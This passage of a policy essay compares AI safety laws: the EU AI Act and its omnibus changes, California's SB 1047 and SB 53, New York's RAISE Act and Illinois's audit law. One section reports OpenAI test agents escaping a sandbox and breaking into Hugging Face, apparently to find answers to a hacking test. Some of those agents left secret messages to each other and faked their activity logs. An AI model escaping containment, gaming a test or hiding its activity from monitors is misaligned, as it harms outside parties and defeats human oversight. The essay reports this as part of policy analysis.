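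The Commission maintained that the omnibus would not lower the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. This is hard to accept, because delaying a rule on hiring software by 16 months leaves people without its protection during those months unless another law provides it. More than forty civil-society groups opposed the omnibus in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*, they argued that talk of simplification hid cuts in the protection of rights, especially over biometric identification and AI in schools.

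Most of the pressure in Parliament was to loosen the rules further. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that members approved the final text on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. One conservative group abstained because it wanted more simplification, and the liberals and two groups further right also thought the changes were too small. The Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the Act, though they welcomed the new ban.

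### Enforcement begins

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, as planned. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

A few days earlier, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Act obliges developers to report serious incidents, but its reporting system had not given the regulator early warning of the most prominent one so far.

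*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes a letter in which researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organizations behind the letter, expected the first few months to set the tone for years. These groups supported the law and still asked for more enforcement, which is some evidence that it had not made them complacent.

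The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions about safety duties for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes supervision before then as very cooperative. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", though he did not announce any such action. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

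The regulator is small for this job. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but the request depends on the EU's 2027 budget. The office is gaining staff and powers, which fits the ratchet argument, but American pressure could still restrain it. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

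The recall power shows that legislators could pass a strong control by giving it a distant start date. Hubinger had expected distant conditions to win AI companies' support in the same way. The fact that the recall power later took effect does not show that a modest rule led to a stronger one, because legislators had agreed to both at the same time.

### Influence outside the Act

The EU has already backed a second code of practice, on labeling AI-generated content. More than 180 organizations had signed it by early August 2026, according to the European Commission. That is about seven times as many as first signed the code for general-purpose models, though many more kinds of organization have a reason to sign a code on labeling.

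Evidence that the Act influenced other governments is weaker. Like the EU's Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, singles out high-impact uses and puts risk-management duties on developers of the largest models. South Korea may have borrowed these features, although its legislators were working on AI bills before the EU finished its own. The Code's safety chapter also draws on company frameworks, so similar requirements elsewhere, such as California's, may have come directly from the companies.

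The Code's influence on the companies is hard to isolate because the leading ones already had frameworks when they signed. The Code added reports to a regulator, which those companies probably would not have volunteered in the same form. These reports do not automatically become public.

### What made some rules easier to undo

The Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, while the omnibus that loosened it took less than eight months. Even a statute gives little protection when the Commission, Parliament and most governments all want to change it.

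The delay will also permanently exempt some systems. The high-risk rules do not cover a system that was on the market before they started, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. Moving the start date from August 2026 to December 2027 gives companies 16 more months to launch systems that may never have to comply. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

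The distant start dates that helped the Act pass also left time to weaken it. Companies had not yet paid for most of the compliance work on high-risk systems, and no national authority had begun enforcing those rules. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. They had a code of practice, a list of signatories and an office to supervise them, so nobody could argue for delay because the tools for compliance were missing. This fits the ratchet argument well.

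But the duty to train staff in AI had applied since February 2025, even longer than the duties on models, and the EU weakened it anyway. That duty fell on every company that supplied or used AI, including many small European ones. The systemic-risk duties fall on a handful of very large developers, most of them American, so relaxing those duties would have done little for the European businesses that the omnibus was meant to help. The systemic-risk duties may therefore have been protected at least as much by which companies they fall on as by how early they took effect. In the United States, the same developers are domestic companies with a great deal of political influence.

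## California's vetoed SB 1047 and its narrower successor, SB 53

Several of these developers are based in California, where the legislature passed a strong control, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, partly because he thought it could make the public feel safer than it was. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a modest rule by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener.

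### What the two bills required

The final text of SB 1047 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) would have required a company, before training a model, to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the company would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and take reasonable care to prevent such harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could not have released the model, or used it for anything except training, testing and legal compliance.

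The signed text of SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), contains no such ban. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, but each developer decides how strict its framework is.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and costly modifications of them | Models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
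| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and no release at an unreasonable risk | None beyond following the company's own framework |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut down training and every copy the company controls | None |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None, though the company must describe how it uses outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of harm | Within 15 days, mostly for events that have caused harm; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
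| Whistleblowers | Employees and officers, plus contractors and advisers who work on these risks | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Keeping up to date | A state agency and a new Board of Frontier Models could change the computing threshold | The Department of Technology sends the legislature recommendations |

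SB 1047 would have let a company judge for itself whether a model was too risky, without requiring a license. The state would have stepped in only if it disagreed. The bill still counts as a strong control, though weaker than licensing, because the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation.

Legislators had already softened the bill that August. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes the ethicist Carissa Véliz's summary of the changes. Companies would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, and they would no longer certify their testing under penalty of perjury. Véliz also wrote that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligence before a catastrophe. That seems overstated, because the final text allowed a penalty for a violation that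 posed an imminent threat to public safety.

Kohler and Klaus point out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (2024) that ordinary tort law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care not to cause harm. SB 53 leaves that duty in place, so a company can still be sued after an accident. SB 1047 would also have let the state act before an accident.

The penalties are hard to compare because they apply to different things. Under SB 1047, a company that spent $1 billion on training compute could have paid up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat, and up to $300 million for a later one. SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for failing to publish or report something, making a false statement, or breaking the company's own framework. It leaves penalties for causing deaths to other laws, so a figure of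 $20,000 per life, which the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization, got by dividing the maximum by 50 casualties, does not describe a penalty in SB 53.

### Newsom's argument about false security

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state had no role. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whatever people used them for, while smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He warned that such a law might leave people with "a false sense of security" about how well the technology was under control. He also wanted a law based on more evidence about how AI was developing.

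Newsom rejected a strong rule using the complacency argument, which people usually make against weak ones. His reasoning would support a wider bill, or a second bill for smaller models, better than it supports a veto. The veto added no safeguards for smaller models and blocked the proposed ones for large models.

The bill's direct benefit (b in the earlier formula) could also have been large, because SB 1047 was itself a strong control. Newsom did not weigh that benefit against the risk of false security or give any evidence that voters would misunderstand the bill. The experiments on corporate pledges suggest that any effect on ordinary voters would have been small.

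Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later is also hard to reconcile with his argument that a law about the largest models creates false security. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and the Public Press reports that only five companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) meet its thresholds for both computing power and revenue. By his argument, SB 53 should create more false security than SB 1047, because it still leaves out most smaller models and does less about the large ones. Yet in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Newsom praised it as a law that "builds public trust".

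Before Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups repeated the objection that it focused on large developers even though small ones could build risky models. Their letter, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

SB 53 responds to this worry a little. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". This fits Raimi's advice to campaigners, though few voters will read a bill's findings.

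In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz objects to Newsom's preference for rules about high-risk uses. He argues that once a company has developed an unsafe system, nobody can enforce limits on what users do with it, let alone on what the system does.

Industry pressure may explain the veto better than concern about complacency. The Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations that had registered opposition, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says Newsom gave in to them. We can't be sure of his motives, and he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous month. But an argument about false security lets a politician reject a safety bill without seeming to dismiss the danger.

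Marcus, who supported SB 1047, made a version of the argument that seems more plausible. He worried about legislators rather than the public, and expected some to be tempted to say that AI "has been taken care of" when the bill covered only a small part of the problem. He still wanted it to pass, partly because it would make regulating AI seem normal. He also predicted that if it failed, people would conclude that Big Tech always wins and nobody would try again. That prediction was wrong, since Wiener got an AI safety bill signed into law within thirteen months, though it was much weaker than SB 1047.

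### The working group's report

People on both sides of the bill expected the veto to lead to more policy. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for one of the bill's sponsors, said in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener that SB 1047 had "inspired a national movement" and that its supporters were just getting started. In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, Bailey (2024) opposed the bill but warned the industry not to treat the veto as a free pass. He hoped for more research and transparency.

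Newsom asked three experts to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047, so this was not a panel of the bill's friends. The final report appeared on June 17, 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any bill, but they recommended several things that SB 1047 had contained:

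- public information about how companies test and secure their models
- assessments by independent third parties
- protection for whistleblowers
- a system for reporting harmful incidents

They summed up the approach as "trust but verify". The state would rely on companies' expertise, but outsiders would check their safety claims. Kohler and Klaus had used the same phrase for SB 1047 nine days after the veto, and urged legislators to keep the approach in future bills. Klaus later worked on the report. According to Transformer, the recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had just vetoed, except that the report hardly discussed legal liability.

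Parts of the report seem to support the view that modest rules lead to stronger ones. Bommasani and colleagues argue that early choices about governance can have lasting effects on later policy, and they recommend laws that generate evidence for future laws. They expect incident reports to show where existing agencies lack the powers they need. This supports starting with disclosure, but also getting the first law right, because its flaws may last too.

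Before July 2025, SB 53 was a narrower bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, both ideas from SB 1047. That month, Senator Scott Wiener's press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure Based on Recommendations* announced that the bill would also require safety protocols and incident reports. The release said the bill would turn companies' voluntary commitments into law, and linked to those they had made in Seoul. The signed law's findings give a similar reason, that leading developers had made safety frameworks standard practice but not all developers reported consistently.

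### The amendments of September 2025

The bill was at its strongest in July. An Assembly committee weakened it on August 29, and a much larger set of changes followed on September 5, a week before the Assembly voted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. They included the following:

- **Audits:** legislators removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
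- **Penalties:** the maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- **Incidents:** a company now has to report stolen or altered model weights, or a loss of control, only if death or injury results.
- **Models in internal use:** risk assessments of these models no longer have to be public. The company sends confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
- **Whistleblowers:** contractors lost their protection.
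- **Company size:** the revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- **Definitions:** the attorney general lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers.
- **Local rules:** the law overrides rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks that cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025.

The change to incident reports defeats much of their purpose. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, explained to the San Francisco Public Press that a thief who steals a model's weights can train away its safeguards. The theft may happen months before anyone gets hurt, and a report that arrives after the injury cannot help prevent it. Companies must still report one kind of incident whether or not it injures anyone, in which a model deceives the company to escape monitoring. This applies only if the deception happens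 outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

The change for internal models is brief but also important, because companies use new models before they release them, and a model that can evade oversight is dangerous inside the company too. State officials will see the summaries, but outside researchers and voters won't.

SB 53 overrides local rules, so California's cities cannot set stricter ones. This probably matters little in practice, since few cities would try to regulate frontier developers. But it is awkward for Wiener, whose July press release, two months before his bill became law, had praised the US Senate's 99–1 vote to let states keep regulating AI.

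The loss of audits mattered most, because they were the "verify" part of the working group's approach. Without them, the state probably won't learn that a company has broken its framework unless someone inside the company speaks up. The revenue threshold also departed from the report. Bommasani and colleagues had called general thresholds based on a developer's size undesirable, since small companies can build influential and risky models, and the trade groups quoted that passage in their letter.

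The same amendments strengthened the bill in at least one way. They lowered the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

It is unclear who asked for which changes. Wiener's spokesman said they came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall many of the details, and his staff would not say who was involved in particular edits. A year earlier, the AI policy expert David Evan Harris had warned a US Senate hearing about this kind of bargaining. According to the Public Press, he said that lobbyists in California persuaded legislators to replace "shall" with "may" at the last minute until a well-meant bill was meaningless.

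The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8.

### How people received SB 53

Like ARI, supporters generally presented SB 53 as a useful beginning. Woodside called its disclosure rules "evidence-generating policy" that could help lawmakers target later rules. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, more than 20 groups concerned with technology and young people's safety had written to Newsom in support of the bill, arguing that similar guardrails would have made social media safer. In *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, Lima-Strong (2025) wrote that the law could become a template for other states unless Congress overrode it. Wiener himself called the bill "very light touch" when a Republican legislator asked whether it would stifle innovation.

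Anthropic was the only large developer to support SB 53 publicly. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company said the bill would legally require what it and several competitors already did. It argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programs. SB 53 can prevent only some of this, because a company may weaken its framework at any time as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

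Other companies treated the bill as a first step toward heavier regulation. Albergotti reports that OpenAI warned of a "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, California's 1970 environmental review law, began as a simple requirement to avoid environmental damage and grew into a source of long court battles that held back construction. SB 53 has less room to grow in that way, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

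OpenAI also asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The signed law makes a similar allowance only for incident reports, and only where a federal standard is at least as strict. Meta and investors in the industry set up political committees to fight AI regulation. Google took no public position. The three trade groups in the letter welcomed the amendments but still objected to the paperwork, the penalties and the risk of exposing trade secrets, and they wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation.

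The harshest criticism came from groups that had supported earlier versions. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, said it was concerning that so few people now qualified for protection. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that if SB 53 were the only AI safety law California ever signed, it would be "nowhere near good enough". Critics told the San Francisco Public Press that the law appears to protect whistleblowers but really protects companies from them. If they are right, the law falsely reassures employees, who could lose their jobs by relying on it.

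SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger before harm occurs, although the Public Press says it does not. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but does not have to prove that a disaster would follow. The criticism is right that most employees and all contractors fall outside this protection, though general California law still covers employees who report violations. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, another sponsor, defended the narrower definition as a balance between public safety and companies' fear of bad publicity and leaked trade secrets.

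Hardly anyone said that SB 53 had solved the problem. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who had recently advised the White House on AI, told Transformer he didn't think that requiring AI companies to disclose how they reduce biological risks would even make the average American trust them more.

### Whether SB 53 needed SB 1047 or replaced it

SB 1047 clearly shaped SB 53. The veto led to the report, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 around it. The new bill kept versions of SB 1047's 10^26 threshold, published safety plans, incident reports and CalCompute. The veto also made it harder for Newsom to refuse a second time, because he had told the legislature that "safety protocols must be adopted" and his own experts had recommended more than SB 53 contained. SB 53 also looked moderate beside SB 1047, and Anthropic praised it in a letter for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last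 year's efforts".

It is less clear that a modest law could pass only after a stronger bill had failed. Other things changed between the two bills. More companies had published safety frameworks, which made it easier to require them. The working group wrote that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown even in the three months between its draft and final reports. The Senate's 99–1 vote had also removed a federal threat to state laws for the time being. If Wiener had offered a bill like SB 53 in 2024, it might have passed a year sooner.

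SB 53 can also be read as having taken the place of a strong law. Since SB 1047 had already been vetoed, SB 53 could only have displaced a second attempt. Some evidence supports this reading. Wiener and his allies spent the 2025 session on disclosure instead of a duty of care or a ban on risky releases. In November, six weeks after the signing, Wiener told the Public Press that he had no plans to update SB 53. He had just announced his run for Congress, so he may have had other reasons to move on.

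However, Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and would have had to sign any second attempt. A strong California law was therefore unlikely while he held office, with or without SB 53, so supporters could not have lost much if SB 53 crowded out a stronger bill.

Supporters gave up more in the negotiations over SB 53. The July version had audits and a $10 million penalty, and the September version had neither. Supporters seem to have traded these provisions for a better chance of a signature, though nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether Newsom would have signed the July version. Complacency doesn't explain the cuts, because no law had yet passed that could reassure anyone.

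In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that brought back independent checks in a weaker form. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system for outside organizations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both. This fits the ratchet prediction that companies become less opposed to the next step, though a voluntary system is easy to support. Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* credits the working group's recommendations for SB 813 and does not mention SB 53. The veto, which produced the working group, may therefore have contributed as much to SB 813 as SB 53 did.

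Newsom's last term ends in January 2027. Wiener's successors in the legislature could then send a bill with a duty of care or a ban on unreasonably risky releases to a governor who has not already vetoed one.

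## State laws and bills that followed SB 53

New York and Illinois both enacted laws on frontier developers within ten months of SB 53. California's law influenced both, though in New York it mainly weakened a strong bill.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, a month before Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill. State Assembly member Alex Bores wrote the bill. According to the legal publication Lawfare, it covered developers that spent at least $100 million on training. It would have required them to publish a safety protocol and use "appropriate" safeguards against disasters that killed more than 100 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that July that the bill would also have barred releases that posed certain risks. This made it a strong control of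 roughly the same kind as SB 1047.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53.

| Provision | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as signed and amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations | Over $100 million spent on training | Close to California's test |
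| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Risky releases | No ban | Ban at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, mostly after harm | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk | Within 72 hours, with definitions close to California's |
| Oversight | An existing emergency agency receives the reports | No new office | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
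| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul said New York's law built on California's framework and gave the leading technology states a common benchmark. She named an earlier law as her model and adopted its definitions, as the ratchet claim predicts. But most of what New York took from SB 53 made its own bill weaker. The final law dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine by nine-tenths. California could not legally stop New York from going further, but SB 53 seems to have worked as a ceiling anyway, because it gave Hochul a finished text to offer in place of the stronger bill.

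This looks like crowding out, although probably nobody involved thought the risk was under control. However, the alternative may have been a veto like Newsom's. Lawfare argued before the signing that if bills like RAISE failed, the likely result was a worse law or none. Nobody outside Hochul's office can be sure whether she would otherwise have vetoed the bill, but if so, SB 53 helped New York get a modest law without displacing a stronger one.

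New York improved on California in some ways. Its law gives companies a fifth of the time California does to report an incident, and the fine for a repeat violation can be three times as large. The new office also has to publish a report every year, so it should build the kind of expertise that Germany's environment ministry gained from its first renewable power law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and has not yet been tested.

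In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores defended the bill as a minimum standard. He compared it to New York's data security law, which requires companies to protect consumer data and tell the attorney general about breaches. The bill was softened before it was signed, but R Street, a free-market think tank, still put the signed version on its list of the ten worst state AI policies.

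### Illinois requires the audits that California dropped

Illinois went further than California. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law adds duties to report risks and requires an annual independent audit of frontier developers' safety practices. Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026) reported that the bill passed the legislature with broad support.

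California legislators had removed a similar audit requirement from SB 53 ten months earlier. The Illinois law is still a modest rule, since an audit alone doesn't give anyone the power to stop a model. But it provides much of the checking that SB 53 lacks. ARI expected checking under SB 53 to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as a set that appears intentionally coordinated. They share their scope, definitions and core duties. California's covers transparency, New York's adds an oversight office, and Illinois's adds audits. The center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with the EU's data protection law. An auditor examining a company's safety practices for Illinois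 will mostly be examining practices that also protect Californians, so one state's addition can have effects nationwide even if no other state passes a law.

The sponsors also present the laws as a sequence. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, a press release that Senator Scott Wiener issued in September 2026, says that New York "built on SB 53" and that Illinois then became the first state to require outside safety auditors. Wiener has an interest in describing his own law as the origin, and the New York legislature had passed its bill before SB 53 became law, so the shared definitions are better evidence than the press release.

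SB 1047 probably also influenced other states' bills. The Carnegie Endowment thought that state bills in 2025 concentrated on transparency partly because of the fight over SB 1047. If so, legislators in other states learned from the veto what a governor would refuse to sign, and they proposed weaker rules.

Lawmakers were also rushing to legislate on AI in general. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) counts more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures in 2026 and cites a Stanford report that 150 such bills became law in 2025. Some state would presumably have passed a frontier law without California's example, but would have been less likely to use the same definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus around publishing safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples. LawAI compares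 the reporting duties in one draft congressional bill to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

### The break-in that SB 53 did not cover

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and faced its first serious test that summer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking anything, so that it could measure how well they hacked. It kept them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the hacking test and broke into its systems with stolen credentials.

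Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, which it disclosed on July 16. OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing several days after Hugging Face had shut it down.

SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The September 2025 amendments limited that category to incidents that, in the California Assembly's words, "actually result in harm", meaning death or injury. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt, so the incident fell outside the category. Woodside had pointed out the same flaw in the rule on stolen weights. The break-in also fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

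The law's separate rule on models that deceive their developer does not require an injury, and it is less clear whether that rule applied. The rule excludes tests designed to provoke deception. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation tested hacking. According to the local news site Mission Local, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Someone could argue that this behavior was reportable if it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

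State officials took a narrower view. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before the researchers' report came out in late August, but the office did not call the incident reportable in its later statement to Mission Local either. It said SB 53 was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

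New York's original bill would probably have covered the break-in. It required reports of incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". According to the San Francisco Public Press, such incidents include a model escaping, acting without a user's request or slipping out of human control.

### What California learned without the law

The public learned about the attack because the victim disclosed it and OpenAI then chose to do so too. OpenAI also let the outside researchers investigate, but only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, even though it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the failure. They still established that about 1,200 agents had found an unauthorized message board and that 700 had joined the attack.

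Anthropic and Meta reported similar break-ins soon afterward, and Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either.

More came out through the attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office opened an investigation and sued OpenAI in November. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its testing, and the company later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks. This is a serious problem for the argument that a modest law supplies the evidence for a stronger one, because the incidents that did most to change the debate in 2026 reached the public through other channels.

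The gap gave people something specific to fix. On August 21, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. It was the first major developer to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not a model that escapes its sandbox without reaching another organization's confidential information, as an unreleased OpenAI model had done when it posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

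OpenAI opposed the law and then asked for a stricter version, as the ratchet claim predicts. But it made the request a month after an embarrassing failure, while the attorney general was taking an interest. It may also have preferred to suggest a narrow amendment before legislators wrote a broad one.

### Wiener, Newsom and the value of the earlier veto

Wiener's view of SB 53 changed less than his view of the risk. In February 2026 he said the law would make a good national standard (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). In July, after the break-in, he told KQED that the law was still strong but that his work was not finished.

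By September, Wiener was saying that the critics who had called his warnings science fiction were wrong. Mission Local reports that he, several AI safety experts and a former OpenAI employee all thought blocking SB 1047 was a mistake. Wiener blamed the veto of that bill and did not repudiate the amendments he had accepted to SB 53. He said SB 1047 would have covered the attack because it had several triggers for a report. He is probably right, since that bill did not require an injury before a report was due. Its shutdown rule and outside audits might also have helped OpenAI catch the problem earlier, although the audits would not have started until 2026.

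The former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. That lost time resulted from Newsom's veto, which came a year before SB 53. It would count against SB 53 only if he had vetoed SB 1047 because he expected to get a milder bill.

Newsom's office used SB 53 to defend the veto. When Mission Local asked about the criticism, a spokesperson replied that the question ignored the law Newsom had signed in 2025 "to address the emergence of frontier AI". State officials had already said that this law did not cover the attack. Of the statements about SB 53, this reply best fits the complacency claim, because an official cited a modest rule to deflect criticism for rejecting a strong one. Yet the spokesperson also said that SB 53 was designed to be updated, and Newsom had conceded, in remarks that ARI quotes, that it "does a little, not enough". He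 then signed the two auditing bills in September, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. SB 53 seems to have helped him defend a past decision without making him resist further legislation.

The sponsors of the three state laws also remained concerned. On September 3, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the Illinois law, called on leading companies to keep to an agreed pace of development, which outsiders could verify, until safety research catches up. They said the pact would not replace legislation. Wiener did not call for a complete pause, arguing that anyone can already download and modify many open models.

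### A year of putting SB 53 into practice

The Carnegie Endowment published the fullest assessment of the law in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls SB 53 "a critical first step" that should not be the last. Scott Singer was the lead author, writing with Ziosi and eleven others. Some of them had worked on the 2025 report that inspired the law, so they were partly assessing their own idea.

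The paper presents SB 53's emphasis on gathering evidence as an answer to a dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. According to the paper, the law has already inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois, and it can give Congress real experience to draw on.

Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs to get enough information about serious incidents, build up its capacity to evaluate models, and respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. The first two were much of the purpose of SB 53. Ten months after the law took effect, several basic choices also remained open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues expect those choices to shape how California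 manages AI risks for years.

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In December, Bonta said his office was monitoring compliance.

Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, an early sign that the responsible office is learning. This is only one hire, but it is the kind of change within an agency that Pahle and colleagues describe.

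### The California bills of December 2026

On December 7, the first day of the new session, California legislators introduced several bills that would impose strong controls. Wiener had won a seat in Congress in November, as The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reported, so others took the lead.

State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers can devote to this work, and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. These developers would have to publish monthly reports on how much computing power goes to safety and how much to new capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period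 every quarter. Becker said the bill would apply to the five companies moving fastest, but did not name them.

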